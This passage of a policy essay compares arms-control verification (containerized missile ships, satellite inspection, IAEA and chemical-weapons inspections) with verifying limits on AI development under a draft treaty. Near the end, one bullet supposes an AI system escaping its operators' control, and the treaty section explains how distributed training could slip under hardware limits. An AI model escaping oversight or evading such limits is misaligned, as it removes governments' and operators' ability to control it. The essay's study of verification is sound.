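Most of these rules would not work for the *Zhong Da 79*, the cargo ship described at the start. Article XIV depended on changes to the ship, but a container ship is already built to carry heavy boxes on deck. A type rule would be absurd, because one container ship with launchers would make every similar ship count as a warship, including much of the world's merchant fleet. Nearly 8,000 vessels of all kinds sail under China's flag alone, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship* (2025). SALT II's ban on surface ships would have covered a ballistic missile in a container, but not an air-defense missile, and its ban on cruise missiles at sea was temporary.

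The photographs show rows of launch tubes, radars, a close-range gun, decoy launchers and extra life rafts, which is less than the headlines suggested. The radars and the gun were still aboard after the switch to the drone catapult, according to The Maritime Executive. The number of tubes is partly an estimate. With four tubes per container and three rows of containers, there were 48 tubes if each row had four containers and 60 if it had five.

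No photograph shows a missile being fired or proves that the tubes held missiles. The War Zone asked whether the ship was a working demonstrator or a mock-up, and whether any system on board could connect the radars to the weapons. The ship's movements are also uncertain, since The Maritime Executive placed it at the Shanghai pier from August, not from the November date given earlier. Nobody has seen China convert many such ships cheaply. The claim that it could is inferred from the size of its fleet and shipyards, and is reasonable because the boxes went on and off within days.

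An inspector at the dock could open a container or scan it with X-rays. Without doing either, they could look for power cables running to a box that should hold cargo, a radar too capable for a coastal freighter, or vents for rocket exhaust. Parmentola noted that firing a Tomahawk produces a large volume of high-pressure gas, which has to escape. Most of these signs appear only once someone has installed the system, so an inspector would not find them on the ship while the launcher is in a warehouse.

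Routine customs checks would be a weak substitute. Officials inspect less than 2 percent of the world's containers, according to a commonly quoted estimate. If they chose 2 percent at random, they would have about a 26 percent chance of opening at least one of 15 launcher containers (1 − 0.98^15). Customs officers choose containers by risk, which may raise or lower that chance. The *Zhong Da 79* traded only along China's coast, so its cargo would not normally have passed through foreign customs.

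The laws of war add some duties, but only once a war has begun. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a merchant ship converted into a warship must carry its navy's external marks, have a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline, and appear on the state's list of warships as soon as possible. An armed ship that could damage a warship is a lawful target. These rules penalize disguise, because an enemy that expects weapons in containers may start to treat other freighters as threats. They do not forbid a state from owning containerized launchers or testing them in peacetime.

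### Chips, memory and cables

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with similar limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so computation serves as a substitute, much as speed did for German aircraft.

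A running total of operations, like a missile's fuel tank, can't be seen from outside, so the draft also limits the hardware. Any group of chips above the size defined below must be in a declared and monitored facility.

| Provision | What an inspector could check | What could make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chip models and numbers, sales records | Training methods that need less computation |
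| More than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Published chip specifications | Training methods that need less memory |
| Links above 25 Gbit/s make separate machines one group | Network cards, cables and switches | Training methods that exchange less data |
| AI chips kept apart from other computers | Contents of the building | Chips that do both kinds of work |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the threshold by accident. At half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cheat with one permitted group would therefore make slow progress, but a cheat with many could combine them. Finding such groups is a separate problem for investigators.

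The memory limit restricts the size of the model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with roughly 80 billion weights. The memory limit also covers newer hardware that the limit on computing speed would miss. Nvidia's H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the memory limit while staying well below the limit on speed.

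The network threshold is meant to stop people from joining small groups of chips over ordinary connections. Suppose each group trains a copy of a model with 50 billion weights, and the groups exchange a 2-byte update for every weight after each training step. One exchange is 800 gigabits, which takes 32 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. Over 100,000 steps, communication alone would take 37 days. If the groups exchanged updates only every 500 steps, communication would take less than two hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that advances that reduce communication in this way could let several sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out one large run.

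Better algorithms would make all the thresholds too lax if they stayed fixed, because the same permitted chips could produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 16 H100-equivalents now would take about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The Allied aircraft rules had the opposite problem, becoming too strict as ordinary airliners got faster.

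The draft addresses this in two ways. First, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. This is sensible, though either government could block the change from lasting longer. Second, the draft bans research that would make training more efficient. The limit on chips, which can be counted, would then depend on a ban that inspectors would have to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

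Some of the MIRI draft's other rules resemble older ones. Weapons still counted under SALT II until their owner had dismantled or destroyed them under agreed procedures, and the Washington treaty listed the guns, machinery and armor to be removed from a scrapped ship. The draft likewise counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also calls for serial numbers where they exist. These are useful, but the German engine numbers showed that they don't prove what is inside.

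The rule on mixed data centers is weaker than a ban, because parties would only "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with other computers, except for equipment that supports the chips. Scher and colleagues cite START I, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. If a building held only AI chips, its power use and network traffic would have fewer innocent explanations. But Scher and colleagues concede that the two kinds of hardware often share buildings today, and that separating them could cost more than monitoring a mixed site. They also acknowledge that no clear line divides AI chips from others, so the rule would get harder to apply as ordinary processors improve at AI work.

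None of these provisions makes a training cluster physically different from one that only serves users. A proposal by Scher and Thiergart comes closer to SALT II's functional differences. Operators would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Unlike the fairing on a B-52, the slow links would themselves obstruct the forbidden use, because they could carry text to and from users but not the updates needed for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code. The groups could still train small models on their own, and the rule would have to change if users wanted services that send much more data than text.

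## Judging a platform by what it does: satellites

Agreements can limit ships and aircraft by features such as guns or wing fairings, but a spacecraft that services other spacecraft has no part that marks it as a weapon. To refuel a satellite, it has to match the satellite's orbit, move close, take hold and attach a hose. The same equipment could bend an antenna, cover a sensor or push the satellite into a useless orbit. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a net for clearing debris would also catch a working satellite. Servicing and attack differ in which object the craft approaches and what it does there.

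### A ban without inspectors

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometers above Earth. The explosion damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it gave nobody a right to inspect satellites.

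Neither superpower wanted satellites to be inspected. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on declassified American records, reports that the Soviet Union accepted a non-binding ban in 1963 only if nobody would inspect payloads before launch. American negotiators later had orders to abandon the treaty talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Both countries had spy satellites to protect. Huber counts 121 launch attempts worldwide in the year before the treaty opened for signature, 48 of them carrying a reconnaissance satellite.

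American officials said in public that their monitoring was "sufficient for national security", but they were less confident in private. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. A memo of February 1967 expressed confidence in detecting every satellite but said that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. Officials accepted this because they thought a single orbiting bomb would not upset the strategic balance. A useful force would need many bombs and a large support organization, which would be hard to hide.

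Vaynman and Volpe quote that last judgment as evidence that early military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart. In context, it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the officials were confident they would notice a large program but doubted they could pick out one bomb.

Their reasoning also assumed that the bombs would be aimed at the ground. A weapon aimed at satellites might need only one warhead. Huber writes that a single explosion would promptly reach about 20 percent of the low-orbit band, and that trapped radiation could go on damaging satellites for months or years. A verifier using the sampling formula given earlier would therefore need to be able to catch a single violator.

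The United States soon interpreted the treaty more narrowly than it was written. In November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested a missile that would send a warhead partway around the Earth and then brake it out of orbit. He said the tests did not violate the treaty because they involved no warhead, stopped short of a full orbit and counted as development, which the treaty allows. State Department officials objected that the treaty did not mention full orbits, but the administration overruled them. According to The Space Review, the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

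### The Shuttle dispute

The talks on anti-satellite weapons began in Helsinki in June 1978. NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* reported that American experts believed the Soviet Union had twice blown up its own target satellites with interceptor spacecraft. The Soviet side was more worried about the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. Its negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

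They had some grounds for this, since the Shuttle was designed to meet satellites in orbit and could bring them home in its cargo bay. The United States replied that the Shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect" (ASAT means anti-satellite), but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that promise. American officials, for their part, worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.

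Vaynman and Volpe argue that these disagreements stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador in May 1979 that the current round was making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft. This suggests that the invasion may have mattered more than Vaynman and Volpe's theory allows. Diplomats tend to sound hopeful when addressing the other side, though, so his remarks don't show that anyone had solved the verification problem.

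In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against all weapons in space. In the White House memo *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the performance of the shuttle *Columbia* may have prompted the offer. In a March 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration explained why it rejected a comprehensive ban. Some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, which the administration argued "makes it impossible to verify compliance". It said inspections might help, but the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". A third round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, also failed. Vaynman and Volpe say that American officials still wanted on-site inspection but would not accept its risks, though the document they cite for this dates from January 1985.

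Verification was probably not the only obstacle. The United States destroyed a satellite with its own missile in 1985, and a government preparing such a test has a reason to call a ban unverifiable whether or not it is. An earlier paper from the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space policy, argues that all the major powers have preferred freedom of action in space to enforceable limits. But the technical problem was real, because a comprehensive anti-satellite ban covers an ability that many ordinary spacecraft have. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, bans a particular object, and an instrument can detect the uranium or plutonium in a warhead.

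### Checking an object in orbit

The easiest time to look for a warhead is before launch. Inspectors could put a detector next to the satellite for hours, as American scientists did with the missile tube on the *Slava*, and then watch the satellite until liftoff. By Huber's count, only 5 percent of launches now carry a reconnaissance satellite, down from 40 percent in 1966–67, so secrecy is less of an obstacle. The method depends on states declaring their launches and admitting inspectors. It would also do little to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, since inspecting a servicing craft would only confirm that it has an arm, which its owner had already declared.

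After launch, radars and telescopes can follow a satellite. The public catalog lists about 45,000 objects in orbit, of which about 17,000 are payloads. Tracking reveals maneuvers, close approaches and loss of control, but not what is inside a satellite. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* notes that only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems, so other countries may not believe accusations from those that do.

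Canada looked for an answer to both problems in the 1980s. Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985), prepared for the Canadian foreign ministry, studied how one satellite could examine another. Several countries would run the satellite together. According to Dorn's *PAXSAT* (1987), the craft would carry radar and visible-light and infrared cameras, and the study found that it could determine a satellite's type "with considerable certainty". The study also concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the necessary technology. Dorn, who campaigned for international monitoring, admitted that nobody had settled who should receive the data. Canada never built the satellite. It might have identified a purpose-built laser or interceptor, but a picture of a robotic arm would not have settled the argument about the Shuttle.

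An inspector satellite also has to approach its target the same way an attacker would. NASA worried in the 1960s that a suspect satellite might carry booby traps, and the suspect satellite's owner has as much reason to worry about the inspector. Huber therefore expects that inspector satellites would themselves need to be inspected on the ground, partly to show that they are harmless.

### Measuring radiation from a distance

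An inspector who wants to know whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon can look for neutrons. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) proposes using the fast protons that the Earth's magnetic field traps about 2,000 kilometers up. These protons knock many neutrons out of uranium but very few out of the aluminum and plastics in an ordinary satellite.

Danagoulian estimates that a thermonuclear weapon in that orbit would emit about 15 billion neutrons an hour. A detector 30 centimeters square, 4 kilometers away, would intercept about seven of them an hour. It would register only 0.54 percent of those, and it would miss 23 percent of the observing time because it has to ignore readings whenever charged particles strike it. That leaves an average of one registered neutron every day and a half, or five in 7.2 days. The chance of registering none in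 that time is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, so about a week of observation would reveal the weapon more than 99 percent of the time. The required time grows with the square of the distance, so at 10 kilometers it would be 45 days.

The result assumes that nothing shields the weapon. Twenty centimeters of polyethylene would let through only 3.4 percent of the detectable neutrons, and the detector would have to be about 1.6 by 1.7 meters to finish in a week. A larger detector also collects more stray neutrons from the atmosphere. Danagoulian's simulations put the expected number of false counts below 0.011 for the small detector. Multiplying that limit by 29 to account for the larger detector gives about 0.3, so a single neutron would no longer be convincing. But the shielding would trap heat, which might harm a weapon meant to last for years. Lead and tungsten also give off neutrons under proton bombardment,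 so a positive result would need further checking.

Most satellites orbit lower, where there are fewer fast protons. Huber's inspector would supply its own radiation, a narrow beam of high-energy photons that splits uranium and plutonium nuclei, releasing neutrons. Huber simulated inspecting 7,852 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites for one hidden warhead. A fleet of 69 inspectors could visit them all in five years, with a 90 percent chance of recognizing the warhead. Inspection would expose each satellite to at most about 1 percent of the radiation it already gets from space.

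| | Danagoulian | Huber, following the target | Huber, flying past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of radiation | Natural protons | Photon beam | Photon beam |
| Distance | 4 km | Up to 1.76 km | Up to 0.71 km |
| Observation time | 7.2 days | About 6 minutes | Under 1 second |
| Detector area | 0.09 m² | 1 m² | 10 m² |
| Main assumptions | Unshielded weapon; orbit near 2,000 km | Target holds its orbit; a suitable laser exists for use in space | The same, with a laser that fires ten times as often |

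A smaller fleet of seventeen inspectors could check a random tenth of the constellation in five years. A state that had hidden five warheads would run a 37 percent risk of discovery, which Huber thinks may be enough to deter it. A state that had hidden one would run only a 9 percent risk (0.1 × 0.9), and a single warhead is the relevant case for an attack on satellites.

Both studies are simulations. Huber's design needs a powerful, fast-firing laser that nobody has yet qualified for spaceflight. It also needs a treaty, because a satellite could easily move away from an inspector following it. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), the report of an expert meeting in Geneva, concludes that no single method is likely to be enough and recommends combining tracking, radiation measurements and inspections.

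### Cosmos 2553

Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 in February 2022. It orbits at about 2,000 kilometers, in a region almost empty apart from 11 dead satellites, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Independent experts told the outlet that the orbit would suit a radar satellite, but possibly also tests for a future nuclear weapon. Russia says it is testing how electronic components withstand radiation. According to the German research institute SWP (2025), the US government finds this implausible because the radiation there, though high, is not high enough to justify such tests.

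Nobody outside Russia is known to have inspected the satellite before launch, so the public evidence consists of tracking data and government statements. Radar data from the company LeoLabs showed it tumbling repeatedly in 2024, and by December the company had "high confidence" in that finding, according to NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025). The tumbling suggests the satellite has stopped working but doesn't show what it carries.

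SWP describes a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon, although American media, citing government sources, have reported that it carries a dummy warhead. The public evidence supports a suspicion that Russia used the satellite to test parts of a weapon, but not the claim that Russia has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. If the reports of a dummy are correct, Russia may not have broken the treaty, since McNamara's 1967 reading of it permitted tests without a warhead.

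Danagoulian designed the neutron detector with this orbit in mind. A dead satellite could not dodge an inspector. If the detector found no neutrons during a week at 4 kilometers, the satellite would be very unlikely to carry an unshielded thermonuclear weapon. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because a dummy with a real uranium casing would give off neutrons too. Huber's method could distinguish a weapon from such a dummy at about half a kilometer. In a real weapon, each pulse of the beam sets off short chain reactions that emit gamma rays for up to a millisecond, while plain uranium practically stops emitting them after a hundredth of that time.

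### Limiting conduct in space

Even if governments can't tell which spacecraft are weapons, they can agree to ban specific actions by any spacecraft or missile. The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, most recently Russia in November 2021. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out such tests again, and that December 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. Russia and China voted against it.

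This pledge is easy to check. A shattered satellite leaves hundreds of pieces or more, which radars in several countries can follow, and investigators can usually trace a missile launch to its source. But a state can honor the pledge and still keep its missiles and practice by aiming them at an empty point in space. The pledge also doesn't cover jamming, lasers or a spacecraft with a robotic arm.

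A rule about approaches, such as one requiring notice before one satellite comes within a set distance of another, would cover the arm. It would apply before any damage occurred, and trackers could often see the maneuver in time to call the operator or move the target. Danagoulian lists several passes at 4 to 12 kilometers by American and Russian satellites that caused no serious crisis. Huber objects that fixed distances have no technical basis and could make radiation checks impossible, and would have the parties set limits by the risk of collision instead. Some object already passes within a kilometer of a Starlink satellite about once a minute. States would have to decide how close inspectors may come, since a greater distance gives more protection against attack but weakens the radiation measurement.

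Conduct rules have worked in space before. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in their nuclear treaties not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, and the earlier paper from the Secure World Foundation credits those promises with doing more to shape the use of space than the Outer Space Treaty. Each side had a reason to comply, because it would lose something valuable if the other stopped. That incentive disappears if a state means to break the rule only once. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) argues that Moscow has long seen destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. Protests over its conduct in orbit would hardly deter a government that had decided on such a war.

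### Which AI harms leave time to respond?

Under conduct rules for AI, a government can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this risk "may be tolerable" because such rules avoid some of the problems of inspecting the technology itself. They don't sort AI harms by how much time each would leave to respond. The cases from space suggest asking whether a visible step precedes a harm, whether the victim can tell who is responsible, and whether anyone can still stop or repair it.

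The conduct approach is most promising for harms that build up through repetition. A state that uses AI to spread propaganda or steal commercial data usually does limited damage each time and has to keep going to gain much. Victims who notice can prevent most of the later harm by closing the accounts, repairing the software or imposing sanctions. Trackers can usually follow a satellite back to its launch, but an intruder can work through computers in other countries, which makes the culprit harder to find. It may also be impossible to prove that AI was involved, but a rule against the act itself, whatever the tool, removes the need to prove it.

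An attack on a power grid can be sudden, but the attacker normally has to break into the network first. A ban on intrusions into power grids would work like a rule on close approaches to satellites, because defenders who found an intruder could act before the power failed. How much the ban helps depends on the time between the break-in and the damage. If AI systems can find and exploit a weakness within minutes, governments may not have time to consult each other, and automatic defenses would have to respond instead.

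Other harms leave little or no time:

- **A pathogen designed with a model's help.** The first outward sign may be a sick patient, and the outbreak may be impossible to contain.
- **Publication of a dangerous model's weights.** Everyone can see the breach at once, but nobody can recall the copies.
- **A surprise attack on another state's forces.** If it succeeds, the victim may be unable to punish the attacker.
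- **A system that escapes its operators' control.** No government may have ordered what the system does, so a threat of punishment would have to work earlier, by making governments more careful.

For these harms, a conduct rule has to forbid an earlier step, such as starting a very large training run without notice or giving a model control over nuclear weapons. These steps are less visible than a satellite changing its orbit, so a verifier would again need access to a state's data centers or command systems to find out whether it had taken one.

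## Inspecting factories that can make permitted and forbidden goods

Inspectors can seldom tell what a factory makes from its machinery alone. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station, for example, can also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors have therefore mostly tracked materials, by measuring how much enters and leaves the plant and testing the residue on its surfaces. This works well for declared uranium, less well for chemicals, and rarely for biological agents.

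### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They must report all their nuclear material and let inspectors check the reports. The operator of each plant keeps a running account of its material, and every so often inspectors compare the account with what is physically there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

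MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Inspectors can easily account for the fuel at an ordinary power reactor, because it comes in assemblies with serial numbers that they can count. Accounting for a liquid or a powder is much harder. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft, the smallest theft they can detect is about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kilograms, which is enough for about 33 bombs. If they closed the accounts every month, with the same percentage error, they could detect a theft of about 22 kilograms in that month, which is still enough for nearly three bombs.

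Inspectors therefore supplement measurement with seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that they don't have to remeasure what they measured last time. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure again, even though the failure doesn't prove theft.

Two targets determine how often inspectors come. The first is the significant quantity, roughly enough material for a first bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, in highly enriched uranium. The second is the timeliness goal, which is how soon the agency wants to detect the loss of that much material. For highly enriched uranium it is one month, according to the IAEA (2026). For low-enriched uranium, which takes longer to convert into bomb material, it is normally a year.

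### Iraq's second program

The IAEA inspected Iraq's research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year during the 1980s. The inspectors went to the declared buildings, while Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at plants Iraq never declared. Their main method used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Governments watching Iraq's purchases were looking for more modern equipment.

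In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash program to make a single bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors came that November and correctly found that all the fuel was in place. But it would stay there only until Iraq was ready to use it, and the inspections did not cover the undeclared plants. War interrupted both the crash program and the work at those plants. The 1991 ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere, and in June a team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

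The agency had long had the legal power to request special inspections at undeclared places, but it had little information on where to ask and rarely tried. The declarations required by the Additional Protocol help provide that information. They cover uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, exports of specialized equipment, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they want to see another building on a site they are already visiting.

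The workshops give inspectors a second thing to count, which is especially useful because a secret enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, and someone has to make the rotors. Baker notes that the protocol also makes it politically easier to visit a suspect site. But inspectors still learn of many suspect sites from national intelligence agencies, so the international system depends partly on what a few governments choose to share.

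### Dust at Kalaye Electric

Enriching uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory picks out single particles and measures their share of uranium-235, which is 0.7 percent in natural uranium. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but still contains some ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure.

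The Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran was nominally a watch factory. Early in 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had made centrifuge parts there but had never used nuclear material on the site. Inspectors asked to take swipe samples, and Iran refused for several months. By the time it agreed in August, workers had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of gas that Iran had earlier said had leaked from its containers.

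Iran maintained that the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and the IAEA later found that most of them were consistent with equipment from Pakistan. The dust therefore showed that Iran had lied about using uranium at Kalaye, but it was not evidence that Iran had made weapons-grade material there. Iran did not have to admit the inspectors, because it had not yet signed the Additional Protocol. It let them in under diplomatic pressure, after an opposition group had revealed other parts of the program.

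Kalaye was attacked again in June 2025, this time from the air. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complains that the IAEA does not report what it has since observed of the site's condition.

### Which states the IAEA has cleared

For 2025 the IAEA drew its broader conclusion of peaceful use for 75 states, the same number as the year before. It was still evaluating another 63 that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). So the agency has given its strongest assurance to about 54 percent of the states that accept its strongest inspections.

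The 63 are not 63 suspects. Ukraine, for example, misses out because the war keeps inspectors away from some of its declared material, and the agency found no sign of a weapons effort there. But the evaluations are slow, and the IAEA's breakdown for 2024 shows how much the assurance varies with the agreement a state has signed:

| States under inspection in 2024 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
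|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material is in peaceful use |
| The same agreements, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material is in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material is in peaceful use |
| Outdated agreement for states with little or no material | 15 | Nothing |
| Nuclear-armed states with partial agreements | 8 | The items under inspection are in peaceful use or have properly left inspection |

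The agency reached these conclusions after more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites, or a little over two per site. It could visit such a large share of nuclear sites because there are few of them. No other inspection system for civilian industry has nearly this much coverage.

### Iran since the bombing

Iran shows how quickly the accounts lose their value when inspections stop. The decline began well before the war, in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Iran also stopped following a rule requiring states to submit the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older rule, which Iran prefers, the design is due only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

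Inspectors kept measuring Iran's declared uranium until June 2025. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there on June 13. Israel started bombing that day, and the inspectors never went. More than a year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

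The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the last figures the agency can support. On June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, which is so dense that the entire stock would fill about 130 liters as a solid, less than many bathtubs hold, though its containers take up more room.

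Nobody outside Iran can now say publicly where all of the uranium is. Some of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in early 2026. The traffic may mean that Iran was removing the uranium, repairing the site or doing something unrelated. Satellite images can't settle the question, but inspectors could if they went in with a scale and a detector.

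Several attempts to restart inspections have failed or stalled. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran canceled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In early June, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but not any of the ten other declared facilities that had escaped damage in June 2025. Later that month, an interim deal between the United States and Iran seemed likely to bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026).

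Iran had not done so by the autumn. It gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the quarter before the board's September meeting, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. The four governments asked the board to report Iran to the UN Security Council. By November, inspectors had visited Bushehr again but no other site, and the bombed sites were still closed, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

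By then, highly enriched uranium that was supposed to be checked every month had gone unchecked for about sixteen months. Iran argues that threats and attacks make normal inspections legally untenable and physically impracticable. The four Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. Even full access would no longer allow inspectors to account for all the material. If part of the stock was destroyed or lies under rubble, they may have to accept an estimate with a wide margin of error, and a few tens of kilograms within that margin could be enough for a bomb. Centrifuges are even harder to account for, because inspectors have had no count of new ones since 2021.

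### Chemical plants and the lists of chemicals

Chemical inspectors face a far larger industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making listed chemicals.

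| Category | Example | Civilian use | Inspections a year before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, one step away from mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 19 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many products | Most of the industry | 169 |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection, so an inspector who finds two tonnes of sarin has found a clear breach. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, yet factories now make millions of tonnes of it a year, mostly for use at the same site. Inspectors can't treat its presence as a warning sign, so they have to check whether the amounts, pipes and customers fit the declared product.

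The accounts are also less precise than for uranium. Uranium that enters an enrichment plant is still uranium when it leaves, but a chemical plant uses up its ingredients, and the yield varies from batch to batch. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of pesticide a year, with a 2 percent uncertainty in its yield, can't account for 200 tonnes, which would be a serious arsenal if it were nerve agent. Inspectors therefore use the accounts as one check among several. They also walk through the plant, compare its equipment with the declaration, and in some cases take samples. To protect the company's recipes, the instrument that analyzes the samples can search only for listed chemicals.

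The 241 yearly inspections covered just under 5 percent of the roughly 5,000 sites open to inspectors. By the sampling rule given earlier, if ten sites were cheating and inspectors chose at random, they would visit at least one of the ten in about 39 percent of years. If only one site were cheating, they would visit it about once in 20 years. The OPCW has better odds at the more dangerous plants because it inspects them much more often. The odds are worst in the large fourth category, where an inspection normally lasts only a day.

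Chemical agents leave traces. Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni in August 1988, and investigators took soil from the craters nearly four years later, in June 1992. A British laboratory found breakdown products of sarin and mustard gas in the samples. A factory is easier to clean than a field, but residues can stay in its seals, drains and waste.

Such evidence also needs a reliable record of where it came from. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, citing a secretly collected soil sample that contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. No independent inspector had taken a second sample, and outside experts doubted that the plant had ever made the chemical. An OPCW team would have sealed the sample, split it and sent it to more than one laboratory.

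### The inspection nobody has asked for

The convention deals with undeclared plants through challenge inspections, which may be weaker in practice than on paper. After 12 hours' notice, the suspected state can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 more hours. During that time, inspectors may watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. The delay might give the state time to empty a laboratory, though not to dismantle a large plant.

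Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work, because no state requested one in the convention's first 28 years. Governments have raised their suspicions in private or made accusations in public instead. One likely reason is that an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it can expect a request against one of its own plants in return. The provision may still deter some cheating, but after decades without a request, a cheat has less reason to fear it than the text suggests.

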